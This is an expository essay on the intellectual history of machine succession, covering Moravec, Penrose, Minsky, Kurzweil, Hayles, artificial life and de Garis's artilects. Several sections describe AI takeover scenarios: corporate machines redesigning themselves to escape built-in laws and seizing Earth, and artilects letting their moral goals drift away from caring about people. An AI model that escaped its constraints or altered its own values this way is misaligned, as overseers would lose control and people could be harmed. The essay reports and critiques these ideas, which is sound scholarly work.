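Computers' success at mathematics fits Moravec's paradox. Moravec predicted that reasoning programs would become "quite superhuman" on faster computers, and he was right that people overestimate how hard abstract thought is and underestimate how hard it is to pick things up. Computers' success with language fits the paradox less well. In 1978 he listed language with seeing, hearing and common sense among the things computers did worst, because large parts of the nervous system are devoted to them. By that reasoning, fluent conversation should have been about as hard for computers as housework.

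He was also wrong about how machines would acquire everyday knowledge. He expected reasoning programs to get it from a robot's simulator, because he thought the symbols in a program meant nothing until a human or a robot connected them with physical things. Language models instead picked up much of it from text. These models are neural networks, which the 1991 paper lists among the fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then bog down on real problems.

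But part of the 1998 paper describes modern AI rather well. Moravec noticed that as computers grew faster, programs that learned from examples were replacing handwritten ones. He expected factories to train programs on large computers, then copy the results into huge numbers of smaller machines. Companies now train and distribute language models in much the same way. Human-level robots could still arrive between 2030 and 2040, as the 1994 talk predicted, but their reasoning would probably reach human level before their dexterity.

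### Retirement from birth

In the 1994 talk, Moravec also described how people would live once robots did the work. He thought displaced workers would at first find jobs entertaining and serving one another, while robots grew food and made goods. This could not last, because people in services need customers who earn money in the primary industries, and robots would not spend their earnings on haircuts or concerts. Money would pile up with the owners of the robot companies, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods nobody could afford.

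Moravec expected voters to stop this. Governments would tax the robot industries to pay pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth until almost everyone had an income. The payments could have another name, but he liked "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". He thought people would adapt easily, since hunter-gatherers in places with plenty of food could live for several days on an afternoon's berry-picking or fishing.

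The pensions would be safe only as long as the companies kept paying their taxes, and by mid-century many companies would have no human staff, so Moravec wanted to build the law into them. A company's planning system might be vastly cleverer than any person, but much simpler modules would decide which outcomes it wanted. Voters could require these modules to contain all of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules. Such a company would not want to cheat and would be "happy to die" to stay within the law. If one went wrong anyway, the built-in rules would oblige the others to cut it off or suppress it by force. Robots would not get the vote, one of the few advantages he thought humans would keep.

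Platt doubted that this would work. He pointed out that companies look for loopholes, and that the rules against rogue companies were a second set of laws for robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the system was unstable and said that everything would depend on how people designed it. He expected writing these laws to occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century. The plan also requires designers to know where a machine's motives are encoded and to set them precisely, which nobody can yet do with a large neural network.

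The retirement plan fits awkwardly with the idea that robots are humanity's children. In the talk, Moravec presents them as possible successors, but also says people should have few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in "disenfranchised bondage". In the 1991 paper, he likewise calls universal robots "literal-minded slaves" near the beginning and "the children of our minds" near the end.

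Moravec's defence was that engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance because humans inherit other desires. He gave two examples from nature, the worker castes of social insects and mothers who sacrifice themselves. The second weakens his case, since those mothers sacrifice themselves for their young, while in his plan the young would serve their parents for life. His argument also deals only with whether the robots would suffer or rebel. Most people would object to parents who bred a child for servitude, even if the child was happy. And the 1991 paper predicted that robot slaves would gradually develop purposes of their own, which is hard to reconcile with a permanently contented workforce.

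In the talk, most of the machines that eventually take over have escaped this arrangement. Companies would set up divisions in space to avoid high taxes and do dangerous research. If the parent company failed, its division would no longer have to serve customers, pay taxes or answer to voters, and it could redesign itself until its built-in laws had little effect. People could also leave Earth and turn themselves into machines, but they would have to give up their pension, vote and legal standing as humans.

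Moravec told Platt that these free machines would soon outgrow the ones on Earth, which were the only machines with a duty to protect humans, and would eventually want the planet for themselves. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". The long human retirement would therefore end when machines that nobody controlled took over the Earth. He again offered the consolation that the machines could bring people back, this time in simulations and out of interest in their own origins.

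### Consciousness and the argument with Penrose

Whether this bondage wrongs the robots depends partly on whether they have experiences. Moravec thought the third generation would have "a kind of consciousness". A robot that ran its simulation slightly faster than real time could see what it was about to do and change its mind if the result looked bad. His 1999 and 2003 articles describe a robot that has put candles on a table. If asked why, it would consult its model of the house, its owner and itself, and answer that its owner likes candlelit dinners and that it likes to please its owner.

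Moravec meant something modest by consciousness. He explained to Platt that when the robot told people it disliked bumping into things, it would be reporting that collisions set off an internal negative signal. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* he had applied the word even more freely, writing that a chess program's consciousness is "pure chess". He showed how a machine could keep track of itself and talk about its own states, but he left open whether it would feel anything.

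Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, had raised this problem in 1990, in a review of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books. He complained that Moravec took one disputed theory for granted, and he set out three:

1. Thinking is computation, and any machine that runs the right computation is conscious, whatever its parts.
2. A computer could imitate everything a brain does, but computation alone does not produce awareness. Penrose associated this view with the philosopher John Searle.
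3. Conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can imitate, so computers will never truly understand anything.

Penrose held the third view, which he had defended in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If he was right, computers would remain subordinate and Moravec's timetable would never be completed. But he thought the second view implied the bleakest future, because robots could then overtake people on schedule, and people would have handed the planet to machines that were not conscious.

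He also attacked the timetable directly, arguing that too little was known about the various parts of the brain for an extrapolation from the retina to carry much weight. He doubted that "human equivalence" was a sensible target, since a general-purpose computer that could do everything a spider's nervous system does would be far superior to a spider in other ways. This objection still holds, because an AI system that can prove a new theorem but cannot work in a kitchen has no obvious place on a scale from reptile to human.

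Moravec's list of publications includes an open letter to Penrose dated February 1990, the same month as the review. The Library and Information Technology Association printed the letter two years later. Penrose returned to the subject in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which Moravec reviewed under the title *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (1995). The title refers to Penrose's idea that the missing ingredient lies in the physics of gravity.

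In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec made his case more carefully than he had in *Mind Children*. He acknowledged that brilliant people disagreed about whether a machine could do everything a brain does. He thought the answer depended on whether minds arise entirely from physical law and whether computers can simulate physical law, and he saw no good evidence against either. He said he would be shown wrong if computers grew powerful enough to match a whole brain but still lacked some human or animal skill. Scientists would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack.

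This is a fair answer to Penrose's third view, but the test is hard to apply because a robot might fail for lack of memory or a good program rather than because a principle is missing. It does not answer Searle's view, which allows that a robot might do everything a human can. Searle's best-known argument, the Chinese Room, imagines a person who follows written rules to produce intelligent replies in Chinese without understanding a word. In a 1999 letter to the *New York Times*, Moravec called the argument absurd because a person working by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years and billions of notes for each second of conversation. The scale of the task is a good reason to distrust anyone's intuitions about the room, but it does not show that the room, or a robot, would understand anything.

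## Minsky, Kurzweil and the view that people will become the machines

In Hans Moravec's main forecast, machines would overtake most people, who would become first pensioners and later records in the machines' memory. From the start, he also suggested that people could avoid this by becoming machines themselves. Some of them would then be among humanity's successors instead of being replaced by them. Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil later based their own forecasts on this possibility.

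### The robot surgeon

In his 1978 essay, Moravec offered the alternative to people who, like him, had "very egocentric world views" and did not want their own creations to upstage them. He first rejected two other options. Genetic engineers might design cleverer generations of humans, but he thought this was just building robots out of protein, a poor material for life in space, and that superhuman descendants would threaten living people as much as superhuman robots would. Surgeons might move a human brain into a manufactured body, but the brain would be no cleverer. He wanted a process that would give an individual all the machines' advantages "at small personal cost".

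He called his answer "transmigration", an old word for the passage of a soul into another body. It is an early description of mind uploading, and it goes as follows:

1. The patient lies awake, with the skull but not the brain anaesthetised, beside a computer that could match a human mind but has no program to run.
2. A robot surgeon opens the skull and scans a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface to find their structure and chemistry.
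3. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump and wires it up to receive the same inputs. Surgeon and patient check that the program behaves as the neurons do.
4. The surgeon puts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain and hands the patient a button. Pressing it switches the program in and the neurons out. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference.
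5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the neurons and starts on the next clump.
6. When the whole brain has gone, the surgeon disconnects the old body and installs the computer in a new one.

Moravec's figure of 40 billion neurons makes 400 million clumps of 100. At one clump a second, the operation would take nearly thirteen years, so the surgeon would have to work on many clumps at once, and the patient could test only a few of them. The surgeon would also have to be a machine that could work out what living brain tissue does and write a program to replace it. Machines would therefore have to be very capable before the first patient could become one.

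The button test can expose a bad simulation but can't show that a good one is conscious. A good simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the neurons did, and the patient's words and movements depend on those signals, so he would report no difference even if some experience had disappeared. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that experience is unlikely to fade unnoticed like this, because a rational, attentive patient would have to be badly wrong about what he was feeling. His argument is a reason to doubt that experience would fade, but it doesn't provide a way to check whether it has.

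Moravec was more interested in what would happen afterwards. The patient could turn up the computer's speed and think a thousand times faster, keep a spare copy on tape in case of accidents, or travel by laser beam to a body built somewhere else. Two versions of a person could live separately and later merge their memories, and two different people could merge theirs too.

No mind could hold everything such a civilisation knew, so people would keep swapping their own skills and memories for better ones. The procedure was for people too egocentric to let machines overtake them, but Moravec expected that its users would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences, and that the idea of "you" would become "fuzzy" and give way to larger, communal egos. He thought dolphins, whales and elephants could also join.

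### A person as a pattern

The operation saves the patient only if a person can survive the loss of the whole brain. Moravec (1986), in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, defended this premise by contrasting two views of what a person is. Body identity, as he called the first, holds that a person is a particular body, so destroying the body kills the person. Pattern identity holds that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever carries it out. Moravec held the second view, writing, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved."

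He explained the difference with a matter transmitter, a science-fiction machine that takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which builds an identical body out of local atoms. If body identity is right, the machine kills the traveller and the person who walks out of the receiver is an impostor, whereas pattern identity implies that the traveller survives and arrives there.

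Moravec then supposed that two receivers pick up the same description. He argued that both of the people who walk out are the traveller, just as a sentence printed in many copies of a book is still one message. In his view, if somebody kills one of them immediately, nobody has died, because everything the traveller might have thought or done is still possible. But the two start to diverge as soon as they have different experiences, and after a year they are two people, so killing either is murder.

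The comparison with a message assumes that destroying one copy of a person does no harm if another survives. This is true of messages because readers want only the content, and the copies themselves have nothing to lose. Suppose that a scanner copies a patient's brain without harming it. A machine wakes up with the patient's memories, but the patient is still on the table and will still die. Moravec attributed the fear of death in such cases to an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when each person had only one copy. Yet by his own rule the patient and the machine begin to diverge at once, so the patient soon has experiences that no copy preserves.

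The robot surgeon avoids this problem only by throwing the neurons away. If it kept them and put them back together, a living human would get up from the table and claim to be the patient, and most people would probably agree.

Moravec's rule about divergence also implies that an upload might not remain the same person for long. He called a backup tape a record of "a slightly different person" because its owner had changed since making it. An upload that thinks a thousand times faster would have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year, and Moravec expected it to rewrite parts of itself as well. By then it might be more like a descendant of the patient than the patient. This would not trouble someone content to have mind children, but Moravec was writing for people who wanted to live on into that future themselves.

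He also suggested gentler methods for "the squeamish". In one, a person wears a computer like a pair of glasses for most of a lifetime, and it learns to predict everything the wearer does. When the wearer dies, the computer moves into a mechanical body and takes the wearer's place. This method fits pattern identity poorly, because a computer that learns from outside might copy the behaviour without copying the process that produced it. In another, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the halves of the brain, and connect the cut ends to a computer. The computer passes messages between the halves, learns to think as they do, and gradually replaces them as the brain fails.

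### Minsky's replacement parts

Minsky, who co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion by considering medicine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for the October issue of *Scientific American*, Minsky (1994) observed that better health care had greatly lengthened the average life but not the longest lives. He attributed this to evolution, which favours animals that reproduce early and does little to preserve them once their young can manage alone. A computer can check itself against spare copies of its most important programs, but an animal has no such master plan to repair itself from.

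His remedy was to replace body parts as they wore out. He described hearts as clever pumps, muscles and bones as motors and beams, and digestive systems as chemical reactors, and he thought engineers could eventually build them all. But a person who swapped their brain for another would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity, so surgeons would have to replace it piece by piece and copy what each piece did. Minsky thought they could ignore most of the detail, because each system in a living body has evolved to tolerate small differences in the systems beneath it. He also expected people to add new abilities, perhaps through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, where Moravec had wanted to connect his computer.

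Minsky saw no reason why the result should lack a mind. He dismissed the search for a single ingredient that machines lack, such as a soul or a spark of consciousness, because he thought human thinking depends on hundreds of different mechanisms. When one way of looking at a problem fails, people can turn to several others, and he expected machines built on the same principle to do the same.

The article includes some arithmetic on how much a person knows and how fast a mind could run. Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, had reviewed experiments in which people studied text, pictures and music and then took memory tests. They never retained more than about 2 bits a second for long. Minsky imagined someone learning at that rate for twelve hours a day for a hundred years:

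2 bits × 43,200 seconds a day × 36,500 days ≈ 3.2 × 10⁹ bits

That is about 400 megabytes, less than a compact disc holds, so Minsky's figure of three billion bits is right. He also calculated that half a minute would seem like a year to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. This is right too, since half a minute multiplied by a million is 347 days. An hour would seem like 114 years.

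The first result shows how little people learn, which was Minsky's point, but it greatly understates what a copy of a person would need. Landauer's figure covers only what people could recall in tests, but a copy would also need whatever lets them see, walk and get angry. Minsky estimated that the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is more than 30,000 for every bit of recalled knowledge. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec had allowed up to 10¹⁵ bits for a brain, about 300,000 times Minsky's total.

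After describing how people would replace their bodies and brains, Minsky acknowledged that "we'll be making ourselves into machines". He then asked whether machines would replace people, but he didn't think it made much sense to talk of "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's suggestion that people think of future intelligent machines as their "mind-children". The machines in this passage seem to be altered people, so nobody has lost anything to them.

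Later in the article Minsky instead used the term for new brains that people build. He pointed out that these need not start out knowing as little as a baby does. He asked what "our mind-children" should know, how many of them people should produce and who should decide what they are like. These questions make sense only for newly built minds, because a woman who replaces her failing brain with artificial parts already exists and can decide for herself what to learn.

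Minsky's reassurance therefore applies to the altered people, while his difficult questions concern the new minds. Even if everybody who wanted to become a machine did so, newly built minds could outnumber them and take over the Earth. In his closing lines, Minsky asked again whether robots would inherit the Earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." The word "children" describes newly built minds better than it describes people who have become robots. But children are separate people from their parents, so Minsky's answer brought back the distinction between "us" and "them" that he had tried to remove.

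It was also unclear how many people would want to become machines. Minsky tried out his ideas on several audiences, and at least three-quarters of his listeners seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. They worried about boredom and about outliving their friends, but his scientist friends said they could use many centuries. The polls were informal, but they suggest that a large part of humanity might refuse the technology if it arrived. Minsky thought such people might be dangerous because they had little to lose, which itself divides humanity into "us" and "them".

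### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil, an American inventor known for reading machines and music synthesisers, turned the same idea into a forecast with dates. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated the computing power of the brain from its connections:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

This is 200 times Moravec's estimate from the year before, which did not count every connection. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this level by about 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 performed about 10¹³ arithmetic operations a second, less than a thousandth of his figure.

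The book predicts that by 2099 there will be no clear distinction between humans and computers, and that people who exist as software will greatly outnumber those who still think with living neurons. In a passage quoted in Weiss's *Posthuman Pleasures*, Kurzweil predicted that the main political and philosophical issue of the twenty-first century would be "the definition of who we are".

Kurzweil gave the fullest account of the merger in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Moravec read the draft as an expert, and Minsky contributed ideas to the dialogues. The book divides the history of the universe into six epochs and names the fifth "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence". In a related article, *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil defined the Singularity as a future period when technology changes so fast that it irreversibly alters human life. He thought people would get through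 it by combining their brains with their computers.

Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers without surgery. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries into the brain and link its neurons to computers. The change would be gradual, with no moment at which a person handed over to a machine. At first the computers would add a little to what a person could do. The biological part of the mind would stay much the same while the other part kept growing, until almost all of the person's thinking took place outside the original brain.

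Kurzweil preferred this gradual route partly because he doubted that a copy would be him. Like Moravec, he thought of a person as a pattern. The body constantly replaces its atoms, so he compared himself to the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. But he also imagined engineers scanning him in his sleep, building a perfect copy and telling him in the morning that they no longer needed the old Ray, to which he would object. If they instead replaced his brain a little at a time, he would seem to remain himself throughout, yet the result would be exactly like the copy. Kurzweil admitted that this was a puzzle, whereas Moravec had insisted that a faithful copy is as good as the original.

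In the book, Kurzweil predicts that a computer will pass Turing's test by 2029 and that the Singularity will come in 2045. He based the later date on another calculation about computing power. He assumed that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, enough for a billion such purchases. That gives 10³⁵ calculations a second of new capacity each year. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each come to 10²⁶, so the machines built in one year would have a billion times the capacity of the human race.

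The arithmetic is correct, but it would give the same date even if nobody ever connected a computer to a brain. Kurzweil had to assume separately that people would take part in this growth by merging with machines.

Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled "When We Merge with AI", in which he predicts that people will connect their brains to computers during the 2030s. His schedule therefore has machines matching people several years before people can merge with them. AI has so far kept up with that schedule, but the merger looks late. By 2026 AI systems could outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work. The company Neuralink first placed its brain implant in a patient in January 2024. The implant had 1,024 electrodes, and the patient used it mainly to control a computer. Such a device would need millions of times more connections to carry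 much of anyone's thinking.

A merged mind would also be under pressure to give up its biological part. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, thought that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems would probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely", by gradual replacement or scanning. The merger then looks like a step towards uploading rather than a lasting partnership, though that need not worry anyone who accepts pattern identity. Sam Altman of OpenAI took up the idea of merging in a 2017 essay.

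Kurzweil insisted in 2005 that the machines of the future would be human even though they were not biological. He argued that their intelligence would derive from human intelligence and that they would continue what he saw as the defining human habit of pushing past limits. Both reasons apply just as well to an AI that people build from scratch and that never merges with anyone. Such a machine would still count as human by his definition if it took over the world and killed everybody, though Kurzweil did not want that outcome.

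Moravec was stricter about what counts as human. He expected the universe to become a vast computer network in which minds would have to earn their computing time. He compared an uploaded human with a simulated body in that network to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, the upload would first drop the simulated body and then replace its inner mental processes with better ones bought from AIs. Moravec concluded in 1992 that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human", and in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) he wrote that "it will have become an AI".

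The two men also disagreed about how many people would make the change. Kurzweil expected most of civilisation to merge, though his 1999 book predicted that people without implants would be unable to hold a meaningful conversation with those who had them. Moravec thought converted humans would be too dangerous to live among ordinary ones, so his plan sent them away from Earth. In his 1995 essay, they get a severance payment large enough to set up a home in space, and they may be allowed to leave behind a copy altered to want to stay. In space, they exchange designs with machines that began as company research divisions, until it is hard to tell which were once people. Those who delay leaving too long risk being eaten by minds that left earlier.

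Moravec thought people could take part in the succession by becoming machines, but that this would not prevent it. An upload would start out as a person and a mind child as a product, but competition would make them much the same.

### Hayles's objection

All of these plans assume that a mind can leave its body and remain the same mind. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar with a degree in chemistry, challenged this assumption in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She began the book after reading *Mind Children*, in which Moravec imagines a surgeon stripping the brain away layer by layer. She called this "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare" and asked how anybody could think that consciousness would stay unchanged in an entirely different medium, as if it had no connection with the body.

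Her explanation was historical. In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon defined information in a way that ignores what a message means and what carries it:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

H is the average information in a message, in bits, and pᵢ is the probability of each possible message. The formula gives the same answer whether the message is carried by ink, radio waves or nerve impulses, which is why engineers find it useful. Hayles argued that researchers then applied this idea far outside its original setting and came to think of information as "a kind of bodiless fluid" that could flow from one material to another without changing. She thought this made it easy to believe that a person is information and could flow into a computer.

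Moravec's 1978 formula for computing power contains the quantity log₂ N, which is what Shannon's formula reduces to when all N possible messages are equally likely.

Hayles argued that "for information to exist it must always be instantiated in a medium", a line quoted in gnovis' *On (im)Materiality and Film*. She also argued that the particular form thought takes depends on the body doing the thinking. As Weiss explains, she thought people had already become posthuman and wanted a version of that condition that accepts human mortality and does not treat bodies as "fashion accessories".

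Moravec could accept the claim about the medium. His patient's mind always runs on something, first neurons and then a computer, and pattern identity requires only that the medium can change. He could also accept much of the claim about bodies. In 1992, before Hayles's book appeared, he pointed out that people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He concluded that an uploaded human would need at least the illusion of a body, and he allowed a thousand times as much storage for the simulated body and its surroundings as for the brain.

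The best reply to Hayles is that if hormones, muscles and the gut shape how a person thinks, engineers can simulate them as well. Having to do so makes uploading harder but not impossible. To rule it out, Hayles would need to show that a living body contributes something no simulation could supply. A history of how people came to believe in uploading cannot show that, because people can hold a true belief for bad reasons.

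The reply still leaves engineers with a very large task, because nobody knows how much of the body they would have to include. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, but it leaves out much of the chemistry that changes how neurons behave. Minsky may be right that most details do not matter, but someone would still have to find out which ones do.

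Hayles's objection is stronger against the promise that the patient would stay the same. Moravec's upload speeds itself up a thousandfold almost immediately, so when an ordinary human friend pauses for one second, the upload experiences a wait of nearly seventeen minutes. Even a perfect copy would soon have different habits, different company and a different sense of time.

In a later essay for Metanexus, *H-: Wrestling with Transhumanism*, Hayles admitted that she had been naive to think her argument would put an end to such ideas. Transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, had gained far more followers over the following decade. She also objected that Moravec wrote as though people would feel the love and pride for machines that they often feel for their children. Those feelings evolved over millennia of biological reproduction, she argued, and might not carry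 over to machines made in an entirely different way. The feelings are flexible enough for adoptive parents to love children who share none of their genes, but those children are still human.

Moravec agreed with Hayles more than her book suggests, since he also believed that a mind without any trace of a body would no longer be human. Hayles saw the body's importance as a reason to value it and accept its limits. Moravec, however, expected that most uploads would have to give up even a simulated body because they could not otherwise afford to go on existing.

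## Artificial life, Hugo de Garis and a war over building machine gods

The artificial life researchers of the late 1980s wanted to make living things, which did not have to be intelligent or resemble anybody. In 1987 the computer scientist Christopher Langton brought many of them together at the Los Alamos workshop where Moravec presented his paper on genetic takeover. All known life uses DNA and proteins, so biologists could not tell which of its features were essential and which were accidents of life on Earth. Langton and his colleagues hoped to find out by building other kinds of life, mostly in software. Some also speculated about how people are related to what Hayles, in her study of the field, called their "silicon cousins".

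### Organisms in software

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted in *Artificial Life* (1990) that within fifty to a hundred years humans would have designed organisms that could reproduce and evolve into something else. They thought this would probably be the most significant event since human beings appeared.

They knew of no single property that distinguishes all living things from nonliving ones, so they listed eight properties and checked whether computer viruses had them. One such program had recently brought computers at many American universities and national laboratories to a standstill.

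| Property of living things | Computer viruses around 1990 |
|---|---|
| Being a pattern rather than particular matter | Yes, a pattern on a disk or in memory |
| Reproducing | Yes, by copying themselves to other computers |
| Storing a description of themselves | Yes |
| Having a metabolism | They borrow the computer's, as biological viruses borrow a cell's |
| Responding to surroundings | Yes, they detect changes in the computer |
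| Having parts that depend on one another | Yes, erasing one instruction can kill them |
| Surviving small disturbances | Electrical noise, but rarely changes to their own code |
| Evolving | Mostly through human programmers |

Farmer and Belin concluded that computer viruses were partly alive, because they regarded life as a matter of degree. A computer virus is a real magnetic pattern on a disk, and it uses real electricity to copy itself. A sceptic might object that a simulated animal digests nothing, but this objection does not apply to a virus, which is not a simulation.

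Evolution was the harder requirement. In VENUS, an experiment by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, small programs competed for a computer's memory and sometimes mutated. Programs needed "resources" to run, and each part of the memory received a steady supply. When resources were plentiful, simple programs appeared that copied themselves and that nobody had written. Langton made a loop-shaped pattern that grew an arm, curled it into a second loop and spread into a colony, like coral. Neither experiment produced anything very complex, and Farmer and Belin thought getting past this point was probably the field's central problem.

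Farmer and Belin expected evolution to speed up enormously once organisms could redesign themselves. The French naturalist Lamarck had believed that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have offspring with longer necks. Biological inheritance does not work this way, although people do pass on what they learn to later generations through culture. Farmer and Belin argued that artificial organisms could pass on improvements to their bodies too, as if a giraffe realised that a longer neck would be useful and engineered its offspring's genes to produce one. Humans would redesign the first artificial organisms, much as they already redesign cars, and cleverer organisms would later redesign themselves. This would be faster than waiting for useful mutations, provided the designer could predict the effect of each change.

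Farmer and Belin thought economic pressure would produce artificial life whether or not scientists studied it. They wrote that it could be "either the ugliest terrestrial disaster, or the most beautiful creation of humanity". They most feared self-reproducing weapons, because people might be unable to dismantle them even if everyone agreed to try. A war between such machines could destroy the people who had built them and leave behind organisms "even more hostile and destructive than their human ancestors".

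Farmer and Belin suggested that, if things went well, humans might be the first species to create its own successor, and future minds might remember them chiefly for that. They compared how this would feel to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which children develop telepathy and become strangers to their parents, who are proud of them but sad to be left behind. They did not mention that these are the last human children and that the rest of humanity dies out. The parents in the novel had also borne and raised their children, so people whose successors came from a laboratory may not feel the same pride.

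Farmer and Belin hoped that humans would give artificial organisms good "innate drives" at the start, but an organism that can redesign itself can also change its drives.

The computer designer Danny Hillis, a student of Minsky's, co-founded a company called Thinking Machines in the early 1980s. Its motto was "building a machine that will be proud of us", according to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), and Xconomy's *Danny Hillis on Boston vs. CA, Last Days With Minsky* gives almost the same wording. The motto reverses the usual hope of parents to be proud of their children. The company built the Connection Machine, a supercomputer that did many calculations at once, and later went bankrupt. Hillis told Technology Review that a thinking machine would have taken decades, perhaps lifetimes. A motto is weak evidence of what anyone believed, but Hugo de Garis held a much stronger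 version of the same attitude and wrote a book about it.

### De Garis's evolved brains

De Garis, who was born in Sydney in 1947, studied mathematics and theoretical physics and worked in the computer industry before turning to AI at forty. De Garis (2001), in *The Artilect War*, a book he published in a later edition in 2005, described how he evolved neural networks for his doctorate in Brussels:

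1. Each network had 16 neurons, all connected to one another and to themselves, which made 256 connections. He used 8 bits for the strength of each connection, so 2,048 bits described a whole network.
2. A computer generated 100 random strings of 2,048 bits and built a network from each.
3. Each network moved a set of stick legs on a screen, and the computer measured how far they walked.
4. The computer discarded the strings that did badly and copied the ones that did well, flipping a few bits and swapping sections between strings.
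5. It repeated this for hundreds of generations, until the legs walked properly.

In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about chips that can be rewired any number of times, each time with a new string of bits. He realised that he could evolve circuits in the chips themselves, much faster than in a simulation, and began promoting a field he called evolvable hardware. The following year, in Japan, he started announcing that he would build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001.

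The engineer Michael Korkin built de Garis a machine that could evolve a circuit of about 1,000 neurons in seconds and store 64,000 such circuits. Its capacity was 75 million neurons, about a thirteenth of what de Garis had promised, and people still had to connect the circuits by hand. In 2001 de Garis admitted that he had no artificial brain to show anyone. The philosopher Peter Singer told him by email that he was unsure whether de Garis's ideas were those of a "total flake" or a "genius ahead of his time". By 2008 de Garis was running a project in China that aimed for 15,000 circuits, fewer than a quarter of the number his earlier machine could hold. In the book, he had answered such doubts by saying that if he failed, others would succeed.

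He called machines of godlike intelligence artilects, short for "artificial intellects". His fear of them came from his method, evolution, which can produce a circuit that works without anyone understanding why. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, de Garis (1990) expected artilects to experiment on themselves in the same way. An artilect can judge most changes by its goals, but it has no higher goals by which to judge changes to its highest ones. De Garis thought its "moral circuits" might therefore drift until it no longer cared about people, whatever rules they had given it.

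A machine that cared about people would have a reason to leave those circuits alone, since changing them could harm people. De Garis's argument is strongest if artilects change themselves at random, and weaker if they can predict what a change will do. Moravec's plan to build corporate law into robots faces the same difficulty.

### The arithmetic of godlike machines

De Garis gave his estimate of an artilect's power in a 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book. De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, began with the brain:

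10¹¹ neurons × 10⁴ connections each × 10 bits per second = 10¹⁶ bits per second

He then imagined a computer the size of an apple that stored one bit on every atom and could change each bit in a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds:

10²⁴ bits ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ seconds = 10³⁹ bits per second

De Garis rounded this up to 10⁴⁰, which made the device 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain. For an artilect the size of an asteroid, he gave 10⁵² bits per second, or 10³⁶ times the speed of a brain.

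The main physical problem is heat. Ordinary computers constantly erase information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three combinations of inputs, and the gate has lost the record of which it was. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit at temperature T releases at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, and at room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that erased 10⁴⁰ bits a second would give off 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than 150 times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. De Garis knew that such a machine would explode, so he proposed reversible circuits, which keep enough information to run backwards and therefore don't need to erase anything. But these circuits give off very little heat only when they run slowly, and his estimate requires them to switch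 about a million times as fast as today's chips.

He also expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in a laboratory in 2017, but no commercial memory comes close to that density. In the book he suggested that a quantum computer with N bits could do 2ᴺ calculations at once. A quantum computer can hold a combination of 2ᴺ states, but measuring it gives only one result, so it is much faster than an ordinary computer only on certain problems.

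These figures also measure speed rather than intelligence. De Garis pointed out that the best supercomputers of 2008 were close to his figure for the brain but nowhere near as intelligent as a person. His political argument does not need numbers this large, however, because people might fear a machine only moderately cleverer than all of them together.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgs

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, de Garis (1989) called for a world conference on whether humans or artilects should be the dominant species. He soon began writing about the two sides he expected to form. The Cosmists, named after the cosmos, would want to build artilects, and the Terrans, named after the Earth, would want to stop them.

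The Cosmists' main argument is that human lives are short and the universe is vast, so an immortal mind that could explore and understand it would matter far more than anything people do. De Garis wrote that, to a Cosmist, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion humans. He saw Cosmism as a religion for scientists, who could feel awe at what they were building without believing in miracles.

De Garis illustrated this with a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters its bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything with more than one cell. There would then be no animals, no people and no Beethoven. He thought refusing to build artilects would be a similar tragedy, even if they killed billions of people. But bacteria have no plans or fears, so the story leaves out what makes killing people wrong. Bacteria also survived the rise of animals and still outnumber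 them, which makes the story a better argument for coexistence than for replacement.

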